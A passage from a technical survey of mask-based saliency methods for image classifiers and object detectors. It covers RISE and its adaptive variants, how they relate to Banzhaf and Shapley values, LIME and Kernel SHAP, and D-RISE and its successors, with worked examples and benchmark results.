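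HSIC had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods on all four classifiers tested, and RISE had the best insertion scores. Novello and colleagues suggest that insertion restores useful secondary evidence early with RISE because its maps are more spread out, while deletion removes the main evidence quickly with HSIC's sharper maps. Doubling the runs barely changed HSIC's scores, which suggests that 764 runs were nearly enough for these measures. In a separate test, HSIC maps approached their own 13,000-run versions faster than RISE and Sobol maps did.

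Among these methods, HSIC has the best evidence on photographs when only about a thousand runs are possible and the sign of the effect doesn't matter. Neither benchmark includes a centred or regression-based RISE, so it is unclear how much of HSIC's advantage comes from the new quantity it measures and how much from better handling of noise.

### Letting early results choose the masks

Most random masks test some background, such as sky or grass. Adaptive methods try to use fewer model runs by concentrating the masks on areas that already look important.

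*Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (Vasu and Long, 2019) describes IASSA, a method that first slides a 45-pixel window across the picture in steps of 8 pixels. It weights the windows by their scores, as in RISE, to make a first map. It then adjusts this map with an attention map, keeps the region above a threshold of 0.3, and takes the next masks from that region. The windows can shrink from round to round, which makes the map finer.

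The attention map comes from a separate network trained on ImageNet. It relates each pixel to all the others by their features, so it tends to highlight whole objects. The formula for combining the maps, as printed, gives the attention map a negative weight at the published setting, which is presumably a mistake.

Vasu and Long compared IASSA with RISE on COCO. IASSA raised pointing-game accuracy from 25% to 42% and also improved overlap with the labelled objects. But its deletion score was slightly worse (0.188 against 0.185), and both methods had a perfect insertion score of 1.0. The RISE baseline also looks weak, since Yang and colleagues measured 51% to 54% for RISE in the COCO pointing game. All the gains are on measures of how well a map locates objects, and the attention map would help with that even if the classifier relied on the background.

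Quality measured over whole images peaked at round 15 and then declined, which Vasu and Long attribute to oversampling. Each round takes about 0.8 seconds, so 15 rounds take about 12 seconds. Vasu and Long don't compare the methods at equal numbers of model runs, so their results can't show that adaptive masks need fewer runs.

*BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finished map, made by RISE or any other method, and refines it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every position, based on the assumption that nearby positions have similar values. At each step, BOREx picks a square where the estimated effect is large or the uncertainty is high. It runs the model being explained once with only the square visible and once with only the square hidden, subtracts the second score from the first, and uses the difference to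 update the estimates nearby.

For an additive score, this measurement equals twice the square's contribution minus the total of all contributions. Squares of the same size are therefore ranked correctly, but an irrelevant square doesn't get a value of zero. The two complementary masks also help with redundant evidence. In a picture of several goldfish, hiding one fish hardly changes the score, but showing only one can be enough for the model to recognize it. A variant without the complementary masks did significantly worse on all three measures.

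Kikuchi and colleagues used BOREx to refine RISE maps for photographs from PASCAL VOC. The insertion score and the overlap with labelled objects improved significantly, but the deletion score did not (p = 0.89). These tests don't measure how large the gains were. Most of the benefit came within 50 steps, which took 100 model runs on top of those for the starting map. The statistical updating took about nine seconds per image. BOREx also works on video.

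Giving BOREx a starting map slightly improved overlap compared with running it without one, but did not significantly improve insertion or deletion. Insertion improved significantly only for photographs whose starting map had an insertion score below 0.6.

### When early noise steers later masks

An unlucky mask has less influence as more masks are added in ordinary RISE, but in an adaptive method it can affect where later masks are placed. Suppose a relevant cell's true value is above the threshold by one standard error of its first-round estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, that estimate has about a one in six chance of falling below the threshold. If it does, and all later masks come from the region above the threshold, further runs will sharpen the map elsewhere but add no evidence about that cell.

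Kikuchi and colleagues give an example of this. A RISE map for "aeroplane" gave high values to the ground as well as the plane, and BOREx kept the ground in its refined map even though RISE had located the plane. They found that a very poor starting map can mislead the search until it uses up its fixed number of steps. BOREx can in principle recover because it also samples uncertain areas, but IASSA's threshold has no mechanism for doing so.

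Drawing masks mostly from one region instead of evenly also changes the quantity that a RISE average estimates. The correction is to weight each score by the probability of its mask under the original scheme divided by its probability under the adaptive one. This works only if the adaptive scheme can still draw every mask that the original scheme could.

Reserving some of the budget, say a quarter, for ordinary random masks gives neglected cells a chance to reappear. The split-half test from the previous section also needs to change, because two halves of one adaptive run share the same early map and can contain the same mistake. It should instead compare two complete runs with different random seeds, each starting from its own first map.

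## How RISE relates to Shapley values, Banzhaf values and LIME

Cooperative game theory studies how to divide a payoff among players who can form any coalition. It applies to an image if each cell of a grid is a player and the model's score is the payoff. A coalition S is then a set of visible cells, and u(S) is the score when only those cells are visible. Each binary mask corresponds to one coalition, so the scores from a RISE run are a random sample of payoffs.

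*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes each explanation method by three choices: how it removes parts of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results for each part. RISE sets the removed parts to zero, examines one prediction, and summarises each part by the mean score when that part is included. Occlusion differs from RISE only in the summary, and no other method in the paper summarises results the way RISE does. The summary is independent of the other two choices, so the same masks and scores can also be used to compute values that game theorists have studied for decades.

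### The difference map is a Banzhaf value

If a coalition S doesn't contain cell c, adding c changes the payoff by u(S ∪ c) − u(S). This change is c's marginal contribution to S. The Banzhaf value of c is the average of its marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other cells, each counted equally. With n cells there are 2^(n−1) such coalitions, so

B(c) = 1/2^(n−1) · Σ [u(S ∪ c) − u(S)]

The difference map is the average score with c visible minus the average score with c hidden. Because each cell is visible independently with probability p, the other cells behave the same way in both averages. A particular coalition S of s other cells has probability p^s · (1 − p)^(n−1−s) in each. Subtracting one average from the other, coalition by coalition, gives

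D(c) = Σ p^s · (1 − p)^(n−1−s) · [u(S ∪ c) − u(S)]

At p = 0.5, every weight is 1/2^(n−1) and D(c) is the Banzhaf value. At any other p, it is a weighted Banzhaf value, and a higher p gives more weight to larger coalitions. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) analyses an estimator of this value that uses the same weights Hatakeyama and colleagues used for images.

### Shapley values divide the whole change

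A cell's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that cell appears, over all possible orders of revealing the cells. Each order starts from a blank picture and reveals one cell at a time.

In the earlier example with four regions, suppose any one of A, B and C is enough for a score of 1. The score then jumps from 0 to 1 when the first of the three appears. Each is first in a third of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If A, B and C are all needed, the score jumps when the last of them appears, which also gives 1/3 each. Revealing D never changes the score in either case, so D gets 0.

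| Rule | Value | A, B and C, each | D | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | RISE | 1 | 7/8 | 3 7/8 |
| Any one is enough | Banzhaf | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Any one is enough | Shapley | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| All three are needed | RISE | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| All three are needed | Banzhaf | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| All three are needed | Shapley | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Under both rules, the score rises by 1 from the blank picture to the complete one, and only the Shapley values add up to 1. Shapley values always add up to the full change in score, because the credits within each order do.

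With more redundancy, the Banzhaf values can fall much further short of the total change. In the picture with ten sheep, each sheep has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten values add up to only 2% of the change. Each sheep's Shapley value is 1/10.

This can also change which cell ranks highest. Suppose the score for "farm" is 0.9 if at least one of the ten sheep is visible, plus 0.05 if a gate is visible. The gate's Banzhaf value is 0.05 and each sheep's is about 0.002, so the gate is the brightest spot on the map. The gate's Shapley value is also 0.05, but each sheep's is 0.09.

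### Which axioms the maps satisfy

Game theorists compare such values by the rules, or axioms, that they satisfy. Covert and colleagues list five:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the complete picture minus that of the blank one.
- Symmetry: two cells with the same marginal contributions get the same value.
- Dummy: a cell that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two others, so are its values.
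- Marginalism: the values depend only on marginal contributions.

The Shapley value is the only one that satisfies all five. The difference map satisfies all except efficiency.

The raw RISE map satisfies symmetry and additivity but fails the other three axioms. D's value of 7/8 violates the dummy axiom, and the sums in the table violate efficiency. The map also fails marginalism, because adding 0.1 to every score raises every RISE value by 0.1 without changing any marginal contribution.

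The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that if two cells merge into one, the merged cell's value is the sum of the two original values. In the example where any one region is enough, A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging them gives a cell with a value of 1/2. The merged cell's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the Shapley values of A and B added up to 2/3. Redrawing the grid can therefore change the total Shapley value of the same area. The difference map satisfies 2-efficiency only at p = 0.5.

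### Averaging over every keep probability

Shapley values are the average of the difference map over all values of p from 0 to 1. This follows from revealing each cell at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If cell c is revealed at time t, each other cell is already visible with probability t, independently of the rest. The average marginal contribution of c at that moment is therefore its difference value with p = t, and averaging over t gives the Shapley value.

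Averaging the weight p^s · (1 − p)^(n−1−s) over p gives s! · (n − 1 − s)!/n!, which is the weight of a coalition of size s in the Shapley formula. In the four-region example, A's difference value is (1 − p)² when any one region is enough and p² when all three are needed, and both average to 1/3. Guillermo Owen published the general result in 1972.

Shapley and Banzhaf values therefore differ in how much weight they give each coalition size. With 49 cells and p = 0.5, the number of other visible cells is between 17 and 31 in about 97% of masks. Shapley values give each size from 0 to 48 the same total weight, so the sizes from 17 to 31 get only 31% of the weight. This makes it impractical to get Shapley values by reweighting the masks from an ordinary RISE run. A cell's marginal contribution to the blank picture would need a weight about six trillion times its Banzhaf weight, and the run would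 almost certainly contain no mask that hides all the other cells.

### Why a random p needs care

One remedy is to draw a new p for every mask, uniformly between 0 and 1, and use the difference-map weights for that p. The estimate is correct on average but extremely noisy. If p is 0.99 and the cell is hidden, for example, the mask's weight is −100. For a given p, the average squared weight is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 but averages to infinity over all p. The estimate's variance is infinite whenever the model gives a nonzero score to the picture with only that cell hidden. The estimate still converges to the right answer as more masks are used, but a single mask can change it by a large amount.

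Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, where the players are training examples instead of cells. One option they study is to keep p away from 0 and 1. With p between 0.01 and 0.99, the average squared weight falls to 9.4, but the result is no longer exactly the Shapley value. Each of the ten sheep would get 0.092 instead of 0.1.

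A better fix is to base the weights on the number of visible cells instead of on p. If a mask shows s of n cells, a visible cell gets the weight (n + 1)/s and a hidden one gets −(n + 1)/(n − s). With a uniformly random p, the estimate still equals the Shapley value on average. For 49 cells, no weight exceeds 50 in size, and the average squared weight is 9.1, about 2.3 times that of the difference map at p = 0.5. Shapley values therefore need roughly 2.3 times as many masks for the same error if the scores are equally large.

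Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoid large weights by grouping the masks by size, meaning the number of visible cells. For each size s, they take the average score of the masks of size s that show cell c and subtract the average score of the masks of size s − 1 that hide it. The Shapley value is the plain average of these differences over all sizes. They run every mask with zero, one, all or all but one of the cells visible, which takes 100 runs for 49 cells, and sample only the sizes in between. They can recombine the same runs into Banzhaf values.

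*Owen sampling* needs no such weights because it measures marginal contributions directly. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses evenly spaced values of p and draws random masks at each. For each mask, it runs the model with and without each cell in turn, about 50 runs per mask on a 49-cell grid. The even spacing introduces a bias. Averaging over the 11 values 0, 0.1, ..., 1 would give each of the ten sheep 0.143 instead of 0.1, however many masks were used.

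### LIME without its weights

LIME gives each part a coefficient and predicts the score as a constant plus the coefficients of the visible parts. It chooses the constant and coefficients that minimise the squared error. If the masks hide each part independently and have equal weight in the fit, the coefficients equal the difference map.

Because the parts are independent, the other parts do not affect c's coefficient once there are enough masks. It is simply the covariance of the mask value M(c) with the score f, divided by the variance of M(c). The covariance is

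E[M(c) · f] − p · E[f] = p · (E[f | c visible] − E[f]) = p(1 − p) · D(c)

where the last step uses the identity that links the RISE map to the difference map. The variance of M(c) is p(1 − p), so the coefficient is D(c).

Covert and colleagues prove the case p = 0.5, in which the coefficients are Banzhaf values. Liu and colleagues prove it again in *Kernel Banzhaf*, coding a visible part as +½ and a hidden part as −½. With that coding, including a constant term doesn't change the other coefficients if the fit uses all 2^n masks, but it can if the fit uses only a sample of them. LIME in this form is therefore the regression estimate of the difference map from the previous section.

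LIME as people normally run it gives other values. It counts masks that hide little more heavily, and it usually adds a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. Covert and colleagues show that with arbitrary weights or penalties an irrelevant part may no longer get zero. Without a penalty, the weights alone determine what the fit estimates:

| Masks that count in the fit | Coefficient of a part |
|---|---|
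| The complete picture and those with one part hidden | Its occlusion value |
| The blank picture and those with one part visible | The effect of showing it alone |
| All masks, equally | Its Banzhaf value |
| All masks, with Kernel SHAP's weights | Its Shapley value |

### Kernel SHAP and paired masks

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is this regression with the weights that produce Shapley values. A mask with s of n cells visible gets the weight

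(n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of masks of that size. The formula is infinite for the blank and complete pictures, so the fit has to match their scores exactly. This makes the coefficients add up to the full change.

With 49 cells, a mask with one visible cell has about 16 trillion times the weight of a mask with 24. There are far more masks with 24 visible cells, but the 98 masks with exactly one cell visible or exactly one hidden still have 23% of the total weight. A program that draws masks at random in proportion to their weights will therefore keep repeating those 98. Running the model once on each of them and sampling only from the rest avoids these repeated runs.

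Most implementations now also run the complement of every mask. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Any score can be split into an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If the order in which cells arrive is reversed, the set visible before a cell arrives is the complement of the set visible after it arrived in the original order, and vice versa. The cell's arrival therefore changes the even part by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both orders are equally likely, so these changes cancel.

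In the bicycle example, where the "unicycle" score is 1 if exactly one wheel is visible, the score is entirely even. Both wheels therefore have a Shapley value of zero, and their values in the difference map at p = 0.5 are also zero. Switching to Shapley values does not reveal effects that cancel in this way.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired masks make the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so the irrelevant even part no longer affects the estimate. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that Kernel SHAP with paired masks gives the same values as a larger regression that adds a term for every pair of cells. Kernel SHAP with paired masks is therefore exact if cells interact only in pairs and there are enough masks to determine the fit.

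For estimators that average scores instead of fitting a regression, pairing each mask with its complement can reduce or increase the error. Li and colleagues prove that it reduces the error if the product of the two masks' scores is positive on average. Class probabilities are never negative, so pairing does not increase the error for them. Centring the scores often makes the product negative, because one score tends to be above average when the other is below it.

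### Following orders or reusing every run

Permutation sampling, which Castro and colleagues proposed in 2009, follows the definition of the Shapley value. It reveals the cells one by one in a random order and records each change in the score. With 49 cells, one order takes 50 runs, including the blank and complete pictures, so 4,000 runs cover 80 orders and give each cell 80 measured changes. In RISE, all 4,000 masks contribute to the value of every cell. Li and Yu point out that estimators built from sampled marginal contributions can't reuse every run in this way.

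Less data per cell does not always mean a larger error, as with the one-at-a-time method in the previous section. If the score is additive, a single order gives every value exactly, because each step changes only one cell. In the picture of ten sheep, grass always gets zero, and after 80 orders each sheep's value of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.034.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators of Shapley values at roughly 100 runs per player. The image test used a vision transformer and 16 players. The other tests below used tables of medical data (30 players) and crime statistics (101 players). The numbers are average squared errors, in units of 0.00001 for the first two columns.

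| Estimator | Vision transformer | Cancer | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample reuse | 12 | 2,200 | 36 |
| Permutation sampling | 12 | 11 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 1.0 | 30 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Plain sample reuse matched permutation sampling on the images but did much worse on the tables. The other three methods also reuse every run, but they fit a model to the scores. LeverageSHAP is Kernel SHAP with masks drawn so that every size is equally likely. RegressionMSR is the regression-adjusted method by Witter and colleagues. OddSHAP, the new method, uses decision trees to find important interactions and then fits a regression to only the odd part of the score. It had the best average rank over eight datasets.

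On the vision transformer, RegressionMSR had a twelfth of the squared error of plain reuse, so plain reuse would need about 12 times as many runs to match it. But with 16 players there are only 65,536 possible masks, and a grid of 49 cells may be harder to fit.

*Adalina* (Li and colleagues, 2026) extends centring by subtracting a more flexible function from the scores instead of a constant. Like a constant, this function gives every player a value of zero, so subtracting it does not change the values being estimated. Adalina fits the function to the same runs it uses for the estimate, and its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of players.

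### Shares or stability

Covert and colleagues argue for Shapley values because these values account for interactions and divide up the entire change in the score. The second property matters to someone who wants to say that one region accounts for a third of a prediction. Shapley values also don't require a choice of p, and they still give credit to redundant evidence, as in the example of the ten sheep.

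Efficiency matters less in a heat map, where people mostly look at which areas rank highest and min–max scaling doesn't preserve the sum anyway. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) ranked the features of tabular datasets and measured how much worse a model performed when retrained without the top ones. The exact Shapley ranking did best in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. Retraining a model is a different test from masking a photograph, but the result suggests that closeness to the Shapley value shouldn't be treated as a measure of quality.

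Shapley values also depend more on nearly blank pictures. With 49 cells, about 10% of their weight is on coalitions with four or fewer other cells visible. Image classifiers are rarely trained on anything like these pictures, so the scores for them may be weak evidence of how the classifier handled the photograph.

The usual argument for Banzhaf values over Shapley values is that they are more stable. *Data Banzhaf* makes this argument for valuing training data, where each payoff comes from training a model and varies from run to run. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) also argues for using Banzhaf values, to explain predictions from decision trees, but notes that they are very similar to Shapley values.

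Suppose every score of a 49-cell picture has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all the masks could be run. The noise in a cell's Shapley value would have a standard deviation of about 0.004. Nearly all of it would come from the four scores with the largest weights, which are those of the blank picture, the complete picture, the cell alone and everything except the cell. In a Banzhaf value, the noise would average out almost completely, to a standard deviation of less than 0.00000001.

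This advantage matters little for most image classifiers, because their scores have no random noise. In practice the error comes from using a few thousand masks instead of all of them. Banzhaf values are also no more stable than Shapley values in the worst case, since the limit given earlier for a difference value, twice the largest change in any score, is the same for a Shapley value.

The difference map can find the main evidence in a photograph with fewer model runs than Shapley values need, and a second map with a lower p can check for redundancy. Shapley values are worth the extra runs if the values will be reported as shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, so two correct maps of the same prediction can disagree.

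### What soft, shifted masks change

The equivalences above hold when each cell of a fixed grid is either visible or hidden. Covert and colleagues likewise describe RISE as removing each part independently. But the masks that Petsiuk and colleagues use have soft edges and a random offset, so the resulting pixel scores are not exactly Banzhaf values.

Soft edges alone barely affect the theory. If the offset is fixed, we can define a cooperative game where u(S) is the score when the mask is enlarged from a grid with the cells in S set to 1 and the rest to 0. At p = 0.5, the difference value of each cell is then its exact Banzhaf value. Enlarging the cell values into a map gives irrelevant pixels some of the value of important cells nearby, so the dummy axiom holds for cells but not for pixels.

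The random offsets break the equivalence for cells as well. Each offset places the cells over different parts of the picture, which creates a different game. A standard RISE map averages about a thousand of these games, and its values are not the Banzhaf values of any single set of players.

The pixel values are not Banzhaf values of a game with one player per pixel, either. If the score is a sum of contributions from single pixels, each pixel's Banzhaf value is its contribution. In the difference map from soft, shifted masks, the peak at a lone important pixel is only about 4/9 of that pixel's contribution, and the surrounding pixels form the soft spot described earlier.

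A fair comparison with Kernel SHAP or LIME therefore needs the same edges, fill value and fixed grid for every method, and should compare cell values before enlarging them into a heat map. Otherwise the methods are explaining different games, and their maps could differ even with unlimited runs and the same weights.

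## Explaining object detectors with D-RISE

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each one, which may mean twenty boxes for a street scene. Each box comes with its coordinates, a probability for every class and, in some models, an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. RISE needs a single number for each masked image, and none of these outputs is an obvious choice. Boxes may also disappear, move or change class from one mask to the next.

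If a saliency map is based on the detector's confidence in a class and ignores the positions of the boxes, all objects of that class share one map. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, using photographs of a table where a robot assembles battery kits, with several identical batteries in view. The map's highest point was on the battery being explained in only 1.4% of cases. With D-RISE, a version of RISE that scores each detected object separately, it was there every time. The test used only seven photographs, but the failure is easy to explain, because when a mask hides one battery, the others keep the class score high.

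### Turning a list of boxes into one score

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). It measures how well the detector still finds one particular object when a mask hides part of the picture. It writes every box as a detection vector:

d = [L, O, P]

L holds the corner coordinates, O is the objectness score and P lists the class probabilities. The box to be explained is the target. D-RISE sets its objectness and the probability of its class to 1, and the probabilities of all other classes to 0.

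Most detectors first produce a large number of candidate boxes, or proposals, and then discard those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better box. D-RISE compares the target t with every proposal j that the detector makes for the masked image:

s(t, j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j

IoU (intersection over union) is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. The cosine similarity of the class probabilities is 1 if both lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. D-RISE omits the objectness factor for detectors that don't produce an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN. It multiplies the factors, so a proposal scores well only if it is in the right place, has the right class and is probably an object.

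The mask's weight is the highest similarity that any proposal reaches. D-RISE then multiplies each mask by its weight and adds up the results, as RISE does.

Suppose the target is a dog in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector knows only dogs, cats and horses. One mask leaves three proposals:

| Proposal | Probabilities (dog, cat, horse) | IoU | Cosine | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
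| Target box moved 10 pixels to the right | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Exact target box, but probably a cat | 0.10, 0.90, 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A second dog, 80 pixels to the right | 0.95, 0.05, 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

For the first proposal, the boxes share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so the IoU is 0.82. The cosine is 0.60 divided by the square root of 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10², or 0.88. The mask's weight is the highest of the three similarities, 0.51.

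### One set of runs for every object

D-RISE uses the target only when it computes the similarities, so the same masks and detector outputs can explain every object in the picture. With 5,000 masks and 20 objects, this takes 5,000 detector runs instead of 100,000. The main function of the open-source toolkit documented in vision-explanation-methods' *Using DRISE for Image Explanation* uses this to return one map for each detection in a list.

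Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks, a 16 by 16 grid and a keep probability of 0.5. Explaining all the detections in a picture on an Nvidia V100 graphics card took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and classes in one step, and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. For some pictures they used a 30 by 30 grid. The resulting maps were more speckled because finer grids need more masks.

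The D-RISE paper also averaged the maps of all detections of a class, after aligning the boxes. For YOLOv3 this covered 40,000 images, which at 70 seconds each would take one GPU about 32 days. The average map for "sink" had high values above the box, where the tap usually is. The annotators of the training data had not counted taps as part of sinks, but the detector had learned to use them, which the boxes alone could not show.

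### Objects the detector missed or misplaced

A user can also run D-RISE on an object the detector missed, by drawing a box around it and giving it the right label. The map then shows which parts of the picture bring the detector closest to finding the object. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the map had high values on its straps. They suggest that in such cases the network has recognised useful features and the failure probably happened later, for instance when the detector discarded duplicate boxes. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the features.

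D-RISE explains missed objects best when it has access to the detector's proposals. If an interface returns only the final boxes, nearly every mask may get a weight close to zero for a missed object. Min–max scaling would hide these low weights, so the average weight should accompany the map.

For a misplaced or misclassified object, D-RISE can make one map for the box the detector predicted and another for the correct box, then subtract one from the other. In a photograph where the predicted box around an umbrella was too large, the difference was concentrated on the handle. In another, YOLOv3 misclassified a television as a microwave. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this error to the television's surroundings in their text, but their figure caption says the model confused the television's panel with a microwave's. Subtracting the maps shows where they differ, but a person still has to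 interpret what the detector was responding to there.

Raw maps also contain the offset described in the second section, and the two offsets usually differ. Subtracting each set's average weight from its weights before comparing the maps corrects for this.

In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested how well saliency maps explain the errors of Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a text prompt. They revealed each picture region by region, in the order given by the map for the correct box and label, and checked whether the detector identified the object correctly at any point. With D-RISE maps, it did so for 50% of the misclassified objects in their COCO sample and 27% of the missed ones. In these cases the detector could recognise the object, but something else in the picture had interfered.

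### Evidence from COCO, planted markers and users

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with two methods that use gradients, on all of YOLOv3's detections in the COCO validation images:

| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
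| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The comparison favours D-RISE in two ways. The other two methods were designed for classifiers, so they explained only a box's class probability. The deletion and insertion scores also measured changes in the similarity that D-RISE uses to build its maps. Even so, D-RISE scored only slightly better than plain gradients on deletion.

In a stronger test, Petsiuk and colleagues added false clues to COCO images and trained YOLOv3 on them. They drew a blue dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant and a yellow dot at the top right corner of the box around every stop sign. The detector evidently came to rely on the dots, because on unaltered test images its accuracy fell by 11% of its previous level for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, and stayed the same for other classes.

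When they then moved a blue dot well away from the hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection was high on the dot. When the dot was inside the hydrant's box, the predicted box became narrower. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the top left corner, which could have alerted someone who didn't know about the dots. The cause of the error is known here, which is rare in tests of saliency maps. But the evidence is a few examples and the average maps, so we can't tell how often D-RISE would find such a clue in a single picture.

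Petsiuk and colleagues also replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, and the maps became unintelligible. This shows that D-RISE doesn't merely trace edges in the picture, since a map of edges would look the same whatever the model had learned. The test is easy for D-RISE to pass, however, because its only information about the picture comes from the model's outputs.

The user study covered 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a much weaker version, YOLOv3-Tiny, had detected correctly. For each object, workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk saw one D-RISE map from each detector and rated which explanation was better. The study had 32 participants and collected five answers per object. Workers preferred YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of the answers and YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%, so people could often tell which detector was better from the maps alone. The study didn't test whether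 the maps were correct, and workers may have preferred YOLOv3's maps because they looked cleaner.

### What the single score can hide

A weight of 0.5 can mean that the box's overlap with the target has halved, or that the box is in exactly the right place but its objectness has halved, and the map doesn't show which. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that confidence usually falls first. When they deleted pixels in the order given by D-RISE's maps, the class confidence of the closest box averaged 0.089 over the whole curve, while its overlap with the target averaged 0.364. A map that people read as explaining both class and position may therefore mostly explain the class. Saving the three factors of the winning proposal for each mask would give three separate maps without running the detector again.

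The cosine can also be high for imperfect matches. In the worked example, the probability of "dog" was only 0.60, but the cosine was 0.88. If all the class probabilities shrink by the same factor, the cosine doesn't change.

Some interfaces don't supply every factor of the similarity. The standard software for YOLOv8 returns only the most probable class of each box, so Andres and colleagues left out the class factor in their tests. In the worked example, leaving it out would raise the similarity of the "cat" box from 0.10 to 0.90, and the mask would get a high weight even though it made the detector label the dog as a cat. Setting the similarity to zero whenever the top class differs from the target's class would avoid this.

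Taking the maximum creates another problem when objects overlap. Suppose two people stand close together, and their boxes have an IoU of 0.5. The detector finds each person whenever that person is visible, and never uses one to find the other. In the map explaining the detection of the person on the left, a mask gets a weight of 1 if that person is visible, 0.5 if only the person on the right is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. With a keep probability of 0.5, the difference map gives the person on the left 0.75 and the person on the right 0.25, and the 0.25 comes entirely from the scoring rule.

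### Objects that are too small or too large for the grid

In a 640 by 640 pixel picture, each cell of the 16 by 16 grid is about 42 pixels wide. In *G-CAME*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) call an object tiny if its box covers at most 0.5% of the picture, which here is a square about 45 pixels wide, or roughly one cell. They show two neighbouring traffic lights whose D-RISE maps are almost identical. A finer grid might separate the lights, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that much smaller cells can stop the detector from finding anything.

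They also report that only 0.9% of the "energy" of D-RISE's maps fell on the tiny objects, compared with 26.1% for their own method. This measure, the energy-based pointing game, divides the sum of the map's values inside the labelled box by the sum over the whole picture. D-RISE scores low largely because its maps have an offset, a background value added to every pixel. If a box covers 1% of the picture, and the map is 0.6 inside the box and 0.5 everywhere else, only 1.2% of the energy is inside. Subtracting the background value of 0.5 raises this to 100% without changing the pixels' ranking.

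A fixed grid also works poorly for large objects, because each cell covers only a small part of the evidence. In *D-CRISP*, Andres and Del Ser ran D-RISE with its original settings on YOLOv8's detections in COCO. D-RISE's pointing-game accuracy was 94% for small objects, 81% for medium and 86% for large. Their "small" group includes boxes of up to about 258 by 258 pixels, so these results don't contradict the findings on tiny objects.

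### Masks from superpixels

Several successors replace the square cells with superpixels of different sizes, as MFPP does for classifiers. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced D-CLOSE, which splits the picture into superpixels five times, with between 150 and 2,400 superpixels in each split, and uses 800 masks per split. It applies the count correction described earlier, dividing each pixel's total by the sum of its mask values, and then combines the five maps by repeated addition and multiplication.

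On COCO with the detector YOLOX, D-CLOSE improved on D-RISE's deletion score, from 0.043 to 0.027, and its insertion score, from 0.81 to 0.91. It was better than D-RISE for small, medium and large objects. It took 70 seconds per object on average, compared with 99 for D-RISE, partly because it used 4,000 masks instead of 5,000.

Truong and colleagues also switched on D-CLOSE's components one at a time. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 76.9 points for D-RISE, 87.3 with superpixel masks alone, and 88.1 for the complete D-CLOSE, so the superpixel masks account for nearly all of the gain. Combining the maps by multiplication mainly raised the energy inside the box, from 12% to 33%. Multiplication exaggerates contrasts, so a region with twice the value of its surroundings in each of the first two maps has four times their value once D-CLOSE has combined them. This makes the map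 look more focused but adds no information about the detector.

Andres and colleagues combined D-RISE's similarity score with MFPP's masks in a method called D-MFPP. They also proposed a new test, D-Deletion, because the ordinary deletion score, like a class-wide map, doesn't separate objects of the same class. If a picture contains several batteries, removing one leaves the score for "battery" high. D-Deletion counts a box only if it has the right class and overlaps the target by more than a set amount. For D-RISE's maps of single batteries, the ordinary deletion score was 0.62 and the D-Deletion score was 0.03.

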